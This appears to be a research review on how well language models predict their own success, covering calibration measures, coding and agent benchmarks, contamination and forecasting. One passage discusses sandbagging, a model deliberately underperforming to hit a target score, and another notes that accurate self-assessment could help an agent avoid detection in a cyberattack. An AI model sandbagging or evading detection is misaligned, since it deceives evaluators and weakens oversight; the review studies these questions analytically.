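# How well language models judge their own ability on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

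## What is self-assessment, and what makes a task new to a model?

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It learns this during pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. The finished model can answer questions, write programs and, when connected to tools, carry out multi-step tasks. Self-assessment is the model's estimate of how likely it is to get a task right. Researchers call this estimate, usually a probability, the model's confidence.

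### Before and after the attempt

In-advance confidence is a model's estimate, made before it attempts a task, of the probability that it will succeed. After-the-fact confidence is its estimate that an answer it has already given is correct. Most research has dealt with the after-the-fact kind, as Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*

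The two are different quantities, and a perfect forecaster would give different numbers for them. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write them as two conditional probabilities. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the model's working, $\hat{y}$ its answer, and $c = 1$ the event that the answer is correct:

$$p_{\text{before}} = P(c = 1 \mid x) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(c = 1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$$

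If a model solves a certain integral in six tries out of ten, its ideal confidence before each attempt is 0.6. After it writes a solution, the ideal is close to 1 if the solution is correct and close to 0 if it contains an error. An agent in the middle of a long task falls between these cases. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) sets the target at step $t$ as the probability that the whole task succeeds, given everything that has happened so far. It doesn't use the correctness of the latest step as the target, because many different steps can lead to a solution.

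In-advance and after-the-fact confidence are harder to tell apart in reasoning models, which write a long chain of working before they answer. If a user asks such a model how likely it is to solve a short problem, it can solve the problem in its hidden working and then report on the result. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning budget to zero when they asked for estimates on single-step coding tasks. Without some such control, researchers may mistake after-the-fact confidence for in-advance confidence.

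### Four ways to obtain a confidence

The simplest way to get a model's self-assessment is to ask how confident it is. The answer, given in words or numbers, is called verbalised confidence. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used a typical pair of prompts. The first shows the model a question, asks how likely it is to answer correctly, from 0 to 100%, and adds "Do not solve it at all". The second shows the same question with the model's own answer and asks for the probability that the answer is correct. Some researchers prefer words to numbers. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the scale. How the request is made matters a good deal. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their confidence first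 and for the answer in a separate request, which significantly reduced overconfidence on two multiple-choice benchmarks. But *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review of this literature, finds that prompting alone does not consistently remove overconfidence.

A second method uses the probabilities that the model computes for the tokens of its answer. In its usual form, it comes after the attempt because it needs an answer to score. The score is less objective than it looks because it also depends on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took fixed answers from five open models on four question sets and computed the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities. The score averaged 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. The ranking of the answers by confidence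 also changed.

The third method is sampling, which involves asking the model the same question many times and measuring how often its answers agree. This agreement measures output consistency, or how concentrated the model's probability is on one answer, whether or not that answer is right. For example, a model can have perfect consistency and a success rate of zero if it gives the same wrong date in all twenty tries.

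Where an answer key exists, repeated attempts can also be used to check a model's confidence, because the chance of success it predicts in advance should match the share of attempts it gets right. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, ran models 32 times on each of a set of command-line tasks. On one task, the small model Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success but failed all 32 attempts. The much larger GLM-5.2 also predicted 88% and succeeded 26 times, or 81%.

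The last method goes around the model's output. As a network processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, here coming success, from those numbers. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, uses the standard linear form:

$$P(c = 1 \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b)$$

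Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations at one layer, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are weights fitted on questions whose outcomes the researcher knows, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read the activations after the model has processed the question but before it produces any tokens, so the estimate is in-advance in the strictest sense. P(IK), a model's trained estimate of the probability that it knows an answer, also depends on the question alone. Estimating from the question alone is also faster. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), it took 25 to 44 milliseconds, while an estimate that had to wait for the finished response took tens to hundreds of seconds.

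A probe's output is still an outsider's reading of the model's activations. Those activations may contain information that the model doesn't use when someone asks it for a number. The output also depends on the questions the probe was trained on.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match its success rates. For example, it solves about 80% of the tasks to which it gives a probability of 80%. Formally, $P(c = 1 \mid p) = p$ for every stated confidence $p$, where $c$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Four measures recur in the literature. Below, $p_i$ and $c_i$ are the values of $p$ and $c$ on task $i$, and $n$ is the number of tasks.

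Overconfidence is mean confidence minus the share of tasks solved:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

A negative value is underconfidence. Because this is a difference of two averages, errors in opposite directions cancel. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids the cancelling. It sorts the tasks into $M$ bins by stated confidence, often ten, and averages the absolute gap between success rate and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$:

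$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

The Brier score dispenses with bins and takes the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - c_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. A forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25.

Discrimination is a separate matter: how well confidence separates the tasks a model solves from the tasks it fails. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen solved task received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half:

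$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{solved}} > p_{\text{failed}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{\text{solved}} = p_{\text{failed}})$$

AUROC is 0.5 at chance and 1 with perfect separation. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every confidence would leave it unchanged.

The measures can differ widely. In a hypothetical example, two models attempt the same five tasks, and both solve the first two and fail the other three.

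| | Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | solved | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Task 2 | solved | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Task 3 | failed | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Task 4 | failed | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Task 5 | failed | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Overconfidence | | 0.42 | 0 |
| ECE (ten bins) | | 0.48 | 0 |
| Brier score | | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | | 1 | 0.5 |

Model A is badly overconfident, but someone who knew to set a threshold at 0.85 could use its confidence to pick out exactly the tasks it will solve. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing between tasks. Finlay and colleagues warn about this weakness of ECE, which rates a model as well calibrated if it gives its own average success rate for every question. Model B also has the better Brier score here, which is a reason to report AUROC alongside it.

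Real models show the same split. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to state its confidence before answering trivia questions and logic puzzles. On trivia, its ECE was 0.07 and its AUROC 0.66. On the puzzles, its ECE was far worse, at 0.34, but its AUROC was better, at 0.77. When the model gave its confidence after answering the puzzles, its ECE rose to 0.47, although in most of Kale's other comparisons the estimates made after answering were better.

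### A worked example

Suppose a model's average confidence before attempting familiar tasks is 0.85, and it solves 80% of them. On novel tasks, its average confidence beforehand is 0.75, and it solves 35%. Its overconfidence is then 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05 on the familiar tasks and 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.40 on the novel ones.

This model responded to novelty by lowering its estimate by 0.10 on the novel tasks. But its success rate fell by 0.45, so the adjustment covered less than a quarter of the drop. If it gives the same estimate for every task within each group, its Brier score is 0.16 on the familiar tasks and 0.39 on the novel ones. The second score is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always estimating 50%.

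Pooling the two kinds of task hides most of this. With equal numbers of each, overall overconfidence is a moderate 0.225. The pooled AUROC is 0.73, which is above chance only because the model rates familiar tasks slightly higher than novel ones. Within each kind, the AUROC is exactly 0.5, so the model's ratings do not distinguish the tasks it can do from those it can't.

Suvarna and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern. Qwen3.5-9B solved 42.0% of the tasks on one command-line benchmark and 21.6% on a harder one. Its advance predictions, roughly 80% and 63%, were 38 and 41 percentage points too high. They fell slightly less than its success rate did. Both benchmarks are public and differ mainly in difficulty, so the result is not evidence about the effect of novelty.

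### Six meanings of "new"

Studies of "unfamiliar" or "out-of-distribution" tasks use these words for at least six different things.

A fact may be rare in a model's pretraining data. For *Beyond Calibration*, three native speakers of Marathi, an Indian language, wrote 201 questions about local events that Marathi news outlets had covered before the models' training cutoffs (the dates when their training data ends). The models could therefore have seen these facts, but not often.

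In work on trained confidence estimators, "new" usually means unlike the data that trained the estimator. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this sense when it reports errors separately for in-distribution and out-of-distribution questions. Data can be new in this sense even if the model itself has seen it before. For example, Finlay and colleagues count TriviaQA as out-of-distribution for a method they developed on mathematics, but TriviaQA is a public trivia benchmark from 2017 that any recent model may well have seen in pretraining.

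Other researchers use questions written after the model's training cutoff. If the stated cutoff is right, this prevents contamination, which is when test questions or their answers appear in the training data. The new questions can still resemble older ones, since a competition problem written last month may require the same trick as fifty earlier problems.

Private questions, which their authors have never published, give similar protection without depending on a date, but they have the same weakness. They can also leak, or reach a developer through the logs of earlier tests.

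Another kind of new task is an altered version of a known problem, such as a river-crossing puzzle in which the boat is large enough to take everyone at once. The wording looks familiar, but the correct answer is different. If familiar wording raises a model's confidence, it should distort the model's self-assessment most on these problems.

Finally, some studies call a task new when it is only hard. People tend to be overconfident on hard items and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. A model with the same tendency would look overconfident on new tasks just because it fails more of them.

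A task can be new in one sense and old in another. The Marathi questions are rare but predate the cutoff, while a newly written long division exercise postdates it but is very familiar. A task can also be new in ways that don't show in the text of the question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, observes that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data and still fail when the goals or the way of interacting change. Here, a task counts as familiar if it resembles the data used to train the model or its confidence estimator. It counts as novel, regardless of difficulty, if it is unlike that data or if the model cannot have seen it because it is private or was written later.

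### Measuring distance from data that nobody can inspect

Ideally, researchers would measure how much each test question differs from a model's training data, but they can't do this for most leading models because the developers don't release the data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests on which it reports results.

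Access to a model's training data only partly helps in judging how new a task is to it. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the open OLMo models, which took 16 large computers a week. They could then count how often the names of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products occur, but such a count doesn't measure how much a new programming task resembles old ones. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains models from scratch on machine-written children's stories that contain essentially no typing errors, and then adds typing errors. This ensures that the errors are new to the models, but the setting is artificially simple.

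Everyone else uses substitutes, such as dates and privacy. For facts, the most common substitutes are popularity measures, which rest on the assumption that what people often read and cite also tends to appear often in training data. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) use a paper's citation count to estimate how often the paper appeared in a model's training data. They checked this measure on 6,048 papers against Google search hits and two open training corpora. Search hits and appearances in the corpora both rose with citations, and papers with fewer than five citations hardly appeared in the corpora. Search hits alone were too erratic to use. For example, a search for an uncited article titled "Is this tragic or comic" returned 49.3 million hits.

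Mozafari and colleagues compared Wikipedia page views with true counts and found an average rank correlation of 0.76. This overstates how well page views work as a substitute, because the sample for each type of entity consisted of the 200 rarest and the 200 most frequent names. A measure that only separated those two groups, without ordering the names within them, would already reach about 0.75. The correlation was 0.41 among the frequent names and just 0.10 among the rare ones. Popularity can therefore separate famous things from obscure ones, but it is a poor guide to which of two obscure things a model has seen more often, and that is where a scale would be most useful for studying novelty.

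### The claim, and what depends on it

The claim is that language models are calibrated on tasks like those in their training data and overconfident on tasks that are new to them. Either part can be false while the other is true. If a model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.30 on every kind of task, the second part is true but the first is false, and novelty doesn't explain the overconfidence. If a model becomes underconfident on unfamiliar tasks, the second part is false. Even a model that fits both parts might do so only because its new tasks were harder.

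Whether the claim holds matters most where a failed attempt costs something. Suppose success brings a gain $G$ and failure a loss $L$. Attempting the task is worthwhile only if

$$p > \frac{L}{G + L}$$

Barkan and colleagues offered models contracts that paid one dollar for a solved task and cost one dollar for a failed one, so accepting was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 0.5. The model in the worked example would accept every contract, familiar or novel. On familiar tasks it would earn an average of 60 cents per contract, close to the 70 it expected. On novel tasks it would expect to gain 50 cents but lose 30. With an accurate estimate, it would have declined the novel tasks or passed them to a person or a stronger model. Barkan and colleagues also point out that accurate self-assessment makes an agent more dangerous in a cyberattack, because a failed action can lead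 to detection and the agent would know beforehand which actions will fail.

Because overconfidence varies between tasks, a correction based on familiar tasks can fail on novel ones. A developer who knows that this model's estimates run 0.05 too high on familiar tasks can subtract that much. On the novel tasks, this lowers the estimate from 0.75 to 0.70, which is still twice the true success rate. The developer has no record of outcomes that would reveal the error until the model has attempted many of the novel tasks.

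## How well do models predict their success on public coding and agent tasks?

Public benchmarks provide the nearest practical test of the first half of the claim, that models are calibrated on familiar tasks. Anyone can download these sets of tasks, so they may have entered the training data. Programming benchmarks are useful here because automatic tests show whether an attempt succeeded. On the benchmarks researchers have tried, the models' estimates of their own success were almost always too high.

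### One attempt at a short program

Barkan and colleagues tested models' confidence before they attempted each of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a collection of short Python problems. The models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. Each model saw a problem and gave the percentage chance that it would solve it in a single attempt. It wrote the program in a separate request. The prompt for the estimate told the model not to solve the problem yet and warned that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake", but didn't tell it to avoid overconfidence.

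Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still tended to give higher estimates to tasks they solved than to tasks they failed, with an AUROC above 0.5, the level expected by chance. Less overconfident models were not consistently better at telling these tasks apart. Stronger Claude models were less overconfident, a trend not seen in the Llama or GPT models, but most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

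These tasks have no human baseline. Barkan and colleagues cite an earlier study of trivia and hand-drawn pictures, in which models separated their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better. The AUROC values in that study were similar to those on BigCodeBench. Weak discrimination is therefore not unique to language models, although trivia is very different from programming.

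### Nine contracts in a row

In a second experiment, the one with the one-dollar contracts, Barkan and colleagues gave the models a chance to learn from failure. The dollars were imaginary, but each model was shown its running total. It received nine offers in a row, and for each it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Earlier offers, programs and outcomes stayed in its context. A model received no outcome for a contract it declined, so it could learn only from the contracts it accepted.

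The tasks came from a pool of 271 BigCodeBench tasks that every tested model had solved and a pool of 193 that every model had failed. The experiment used one sequence for each of the $2^9 = 512$ ways to arrange solvable and unsolvable tasks in a sequence of nine, so the next task was solvable with probability 0.5 regardless of the earlier ones. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the pools were fixed, so for these two models the researchers replaced any tasks where the model's result didn't match the pool. The pools leave out the 676 tasks that some models solved and others failed, which are probably the hardest to predict.

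Let $a_S$ be the share of solvable tasks that a model accepts and $a_F$ the share of unsolvable ones. Its average profit per contract, in dollars, is

$$\text{profit} = \tfrac{1}{2}a_S - \tfrac{1}{2}a_F$$

A model that accepts everything earns nothing on average, and so does one that declines everything. A perfect forecaster earns 50 cents per contract.

Over the nine contracts, GPT-4.1's estimates stayed high, its acceptance rate hardly changed, and its profit remained near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, matching a perfect forecaster's rate, and its profit rose. But its AUROC didn't improve, so it was no better at telling the two kinds of task apart.

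The formula shows how profit can rise without better discrimination between solvable and unsolvable tasks. Suppose a model's estimates are slightly higher for solvable tasks than for unsolvable ones, but all are high enough that it accepts every task. Both shares are then 1, so the profit is zero. If the model keeps the same estimates but raises its threshold until it accepts 60% of the solvable tasks and 40% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 10 cents per contract.

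The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, mostly for the same reason. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. In several smaller models, AUROC fell with experience. No model's average estimate fell to 50%, even though accepting contracts indiscriminately would have led to failure on about half of them, and the prompt included an instruction to treat such failures as a sign of overconfidence.

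### Sound decisions from inflated estimates

Barkan and colleagues also examined whether the models' decisions followed from their estimates. They grouped the contracts by the model's running total $w$ and, within each group, found the threshold $p_T(w)$ that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of every model's decisions.

They then worked out which preferences would justify the thresholds. Let $u(w)$ be the value that a model places on having $w$ dollars. At the threshold, accepting and declining must be equally attractive:

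$$p_T(w)\,u(w+1) + \bigl(1 - p_T(w)\bigr)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

The scale of $u$ is arbitrary, so one can set $u(0) = 0$ and $u(1) = 1$. For $w = 0$, this gives

$$u(-1) = -\frac{p_T(0)}{1 - p_T(0)}$$

With a hypothetical threshold of 0.8, $u(-1)$ is −4, so losing the first dollar matters four times as much as winning it. Repeating the step for other totals gives the whole curve. Every model's curve rose with wealth, as it should for a rational agent that prefers more money, and every model was risk-averse.

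Such decisions are rational only in a narrow sense. The models were instructed to maximise profit, which would mean accepting whenever their estimate exceeded 0.5, but they accepted only at higher estimates. Risk aversion could explain this, but so could the instruction to decline any contract they were not confident about, even on its own.

The models may also base their choices on a lower estimate than the one they state. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they take the close fit between the models' choices and a threshold on stated confidence as evidence that the models state the estimates they act on. The fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because it would be just as close if a model consistently stated 0.8 when its choices reflected a chance of 0.5.

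On either reading, a high threshold partly made up for the inflated estimates. Without one, a model can choose correctly by its own estimates and still do badly. The model in the worked example, for instance, would accept every contract and lose money on the novel tasks. A model that accepted every contract here would break even, but only because half of the tasks were solvable.

Overconfidence should also affect the score of a model that sandbags, or underperforms on purpose. To score exactly 50% on a test, the model must deliberately answer some questions wrong and get the planned number of the others right. If it overestimates its ability, it will also fail some questions it meant to answer correctly and score below 50%. Barkan and colleagues expect that current models would miss their target by enough for an evaluator to notice.

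### Estimates before, during and after a long task

An agent that works through a large program over many steps sees error messages and test results, so its estimates should improve as it works. A short Python problem offers fewer such clues. Barkan and colleagues expected this improvement when they tested agents on 499 of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, each running a command or some Python code. After every call, it estimated its chance of resolving the issue. They told it in the prompt that the accuracy of these estimates mattered, not its success. Because the first estimate came after the first tool call, none was made strictly in advance.

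All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, which performed worst on the tasks, became substantially less overconfident. An agent's last estimate before it submitted its solution also counted for all later steps, so these changes were not caused by easy tasks dropping out early.

In the early steps, the Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve, which raised their AUROC. But it also rose slowly on the tasks they went on to fail, and in the later steps their AUROC fell below its starting value. When asked for a last estimate after submitting their work, several Sonnet models again became significantly better at separating successes from failures. Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC at this final point than after the first tool call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1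 with reasoning switched off. The reasoning models were no better than the rest.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested estimates of success made before, during and after an attempt. Three models attempted 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose tasks require changes to an average of 107 lines in four files. For each model, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, this agent could read the program's files but not run or change anything. During the attempt, it saw the work done after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterward, it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In one version of this review, the prompt asked it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

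| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Finished patch, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Finished patch, search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
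| AUROC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The paper's best-known figure, that agents succeed 22% of the time but predict 77%, comes from Gemini 3 Pro's estimates after it attempted the tasks. Its estimates beforehand were worse, averaging 99%, which left almost no room to rate some tasks as harder than others. Under the one-dollar terms of the contract experiment, an agent with these numbers would accept every task, expecting to earn an average of 98 cents per task but actually losing an average of 56 cents.

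The other two models' estimates were more moderate, but those made before the attempt were still 35 and 37 percentage points too high. Their Brier scores were 0.33 and 0.34. Predicting each model's average success rate for every task would have given better scores of 0.23 and 0.20.

In all three models, the estimate made before the attempt separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary review of the finished patch, although the reviewer had more information. On a task involving a dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser, the agent initially estimated a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on an exact name that it could not look up. The reviewer of the finished patch found the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from what makes the task difficult. With only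 100 tasks, though, none of the three differences in AUROC is statistically significant. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval is 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

All three models gave lower estimates when asked to look for bugs. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates about as much for correct patches as for faulty ones, so the request made it more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart. The other two models lowered theirs more for faulty patches, but again the difference was not significant.

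Estimates made during the work moved towards the true success rates, and by the last checkpoint Claude Opus 4.5 was underconfident by 10 points. But its confidence fell more on the tasks it solved (46 points between the first and last checkpoints) than on the tasks it failed (38 points). Its AUROC at the last checkpoint was 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. A near-zero gap between average confidence and average success can therefore come from a general drop in confidence, without any ability to tell which tasks will fail. When the same model reviewed the finished patch, its estimate was back at 61%.

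In contrast to this decline, the Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked on SWE-bench Verified. The two experiments differed in ways that could matter. Barkan and colleagues interrupted the working agent itself, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to review the record and told it to consider signs of confusion. The two teams also used different models and benchmarks. Researchers would need to test the same model on the same tasks with both procedures to tell whether the direction of the change depends on the work or on how the agent is asked about it.

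Agents overestimate their success on other benchmarks too. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents built on GPT-5.1 gave their confidence step by step on five benchmarks, including the simulated online shop WebShop. Predicted confidence exceeded the success rate with all three methods on every benchmark, and expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. Asking for confidence may also slightly lower the success rate, which averaged 28.6% across five models with the simplest method and 27.0% with the most elaborate.

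### Command-line tasks at two levels of difficulty

None of these benchmarks shows how much the results depend on task difficulty. Suvarna and colleagues tested GLM-5.2, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further for terminal work. They used two public sets of command-line tasks, OpenThoughts-TBLite, with 100 tasks, and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 89. Each model saw only the text of the task and estimated its probability of success before taking any action. The researchers averaged five estimates per task and compared the average with the model's success rate over up to 32 attempts.

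| | Predicted success | True success | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TBLite** | | | |
| GLM-5.2 | about 86% | 72.8% | 13 |
| Tmax-9B | about 77% | 55.1% | 22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | about 80% | 42.0% | 38 |
| **Terminal-Bench 2.1** | | | |
| GLM-5.2 | about 77% | 62.3% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | about 56% | 31.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | about 63% | 21.6% | 41 |

All three models predicted less success on the harder benchmark, which is evidence that they don't simply give every task the same high number. Their predictions fell nearly as far as their success rates, so the gap between the two grew by only 2 or 3 points, and most of the overconfidence was already present on the easier benchmark. On one Terminal-Bench task involving the software MLflow, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18% chance of success and solved it once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and solved it 29 times.

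Among the gaps these studies report for estimates made before an attempt, GLM-5.2's 13 points on TBLite is the smallest, and a user might tolerate it. But its Brier score of 0.21 was slightly worse than the 0.20 it would have received for stating its average success rate every time, so a user would have done a little better knowing that rate than asking the model about each task.

The average predictions in the table are closer to another measure, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in 32 attempts. On TBLite, this share was 92% for GLM-5.2, 84% for Tmax-9B and 85% for Qwen3.5-9B. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it was about 62% for Tmax-9B and 56% for Qwen3.5-9B. All five average predictions are within 7 percentage points of these shares. This could be a coincidence, and averages reveal little about individual tasks. But the pattern would make sense if a model judged whether it could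 do a type of task without accounting for how often it makes mistakes.

### Rating a kind of task from its description

Someone deciding whether to use a model for a kind of task needs an estimate of how well it will do on the task as a whole, before any particular case comes up. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) studied such estimates on 316 prediction tasks from 31 tables of data on subjects such as finance, medicine and transport. In each task, the model received entries from one row and had to predict another entry in it, such as whether a patient has a certain illness. Beforehand, four models read a description of the table and of the entry to be predicted, then rated their confidence from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 1, or predicted the AUROC their answers would achieve.

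These self-ratings were a less reliable guide to the models' performance than the models' predictions on rows without known answers. For example, a model that gives nearly the same prediction for every row has probably found no useful pattern in the data.

A rating based on the subject could have predicted little of GPT-4o-mini's performance, because only 19% of the variation lay between tables. The rest lay between tasks within the same table, partly because some entries are more predictable than others. When Ren and colleagues divided the model's score by that of XGBoost, a standard statistical method trained on the answers, the share between tables rose to 53%. The model was stronger on some subjects than others, but a user would find it hard to use this to forecast how it would do on a new question about the same data.

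In *Line of Duty* (Kale and Nadadur, 2025), five models each wrote 450 tasks that they considered feasible for themselves and 450 that they considered infeasible. Each model later received 400 of each kind and could attempt a task or declare it infeasible. Even for the most consistent model, the two judgements agreed on only 80% of the tasks. (The paper's abstract gives the share of uncertainty as "more than 80%", which does not match its own results.) On tasks that called for expertise or heavy computation, all five models tended to be overconfident, more often declining tasks they had written as feasible than attempting tasks they had written as infeasible. On tasks with missing context, most showed the opposite tendency. These results don't measure success, because an attempted task counted as feasible whether or not the answer was right, but when a model's two judgements of a task conflict,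 they cannot both be accurate.

### Public is not the same as familiar

Models may not be familiar with a public benchmark, so these results are weaker evidence against the first half of the claim than they first appear. SWE-bench Pro appeared in 2025, and a model whose training data ends before then may have read the projects' code without seeing the tasks. A model may also have seen a task and retained little of it. The three models tested on SWE-bench Pro solved 22 to 35% of the tasks, which suggests that they had not memorised many of the solutions.

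Benchmarks are also an unusual sample of programming work. Their makers want tasks that current models often fail, since a test that every model passes can't rank them. Everyday requests may mostly be much easier, so a model whose estimates are roughly right for those requests could look overconfident on a benchmark.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, the model it was trained from. Training on terminal tasks made such tasks more familiar to Tmax-9B, and it was less overconfident than Qwen3.5-9B by 16 points on TBLite and 17 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On TBLite, its success rate was 13 points higher and its predictions were about 3 points lower. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, its success rate was 10 points higher and its predictions were 7 points lower. This one pair suggests that familiarity reduces overconfidence mainly by improving performance, though Tmax-9B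 still overestimated its success rate by more than 20 points.

That error is too large for models to count as calibrated on familiar tasks, at least in programming and agent work. They may still be less overconfident on familiar tasks than on novel ones. They may also be calibrated on familiar material that is easy enough, such as the trivia questions on which Kale found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only slightly miscalibrated before it answered.

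## What happens on private questions and questions written after training?

Private questions and questions about events after a model's training cutoff test the second half of the claim, that models are overconfident on novel tasks. They also guard against contamination, which can make a model look better at judging itself than it is.

### How memorised answers distort self-assessment

A memorised answer raises accuracy and confidence together. Suppose a model has memorised a share $m$ of a test's questions, and on these it is always right and fully confident. On the rest, its mean confidence is $q$ and its success rate is $a$. Then

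$$\text{overconfidence} = m(1 - 1) + (1 - m)(q - a) = (1 - m)(q - a)$$

If $m = 0.5$, $q = 0.8$ and $a = 0.5$, overconfidence is 0.15 on the whole test but 0.30 on the questions the model had to work out. Memorised questions also inflate measured discrimination. If the model's confidence is exactly 0.8 on every question it had to work out, its AUROC on those questions is 0.5. Its AUROC on the whole test is still 0.83, because the memorised questions get the highest confidence and are all correct.

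The size of the distortion depends on the test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports signs of contamination in 13.8% of 513 questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. If models recalled those questions perfectly, the formula implies that the test would understate their overconfidence by about a seventh overall and by two-thirds in philosophy, where the contamination rate was 66.7%.

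Researchers can try to filter out answers that rely on memorised figures. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, kept only the 4,188 of 8,261 life-expectancy responses in which the model's written reasoning showed no sign of the official life tables. But a model can use a memorised figure without mentioning it, so new questions are a safer test.

### Forecasts on either side of the training cutoff

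Prediction markets, where people bet on events, are a convenient source of new questions because they record the date each outcome becomes known. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models for the probability of each event in 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold Markets, a play-money market. The outcomes became known between June 2024 and March 2026, so the training data of many models could have included some outcomes but not others.

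In a forecast, the probability is itself the answer, so it is neither in-advance nor after-the-fact confidence. A probability of 0.2 is in effect an answer of "no" with a confidence of 0.8.

The table shows eight of the models on Douven's main set of 208 questions.

| | Questions with outcomes before cutoff | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on later outcomes | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
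| GPT-5.2 | 27 | 77.8% | 51.4% | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 156 | 69.9% | 44.2% | 26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27 | 74.1% | 52.5% | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 91 | 74.7% | 54.5% | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 153 | 57.5% | 38.2% | 19 |
| Gemini Flash | 92 | 72.8% | 55.2% | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155 | 65.2% | 50.0% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 27 | 63.0% | 58.0% | 5 |

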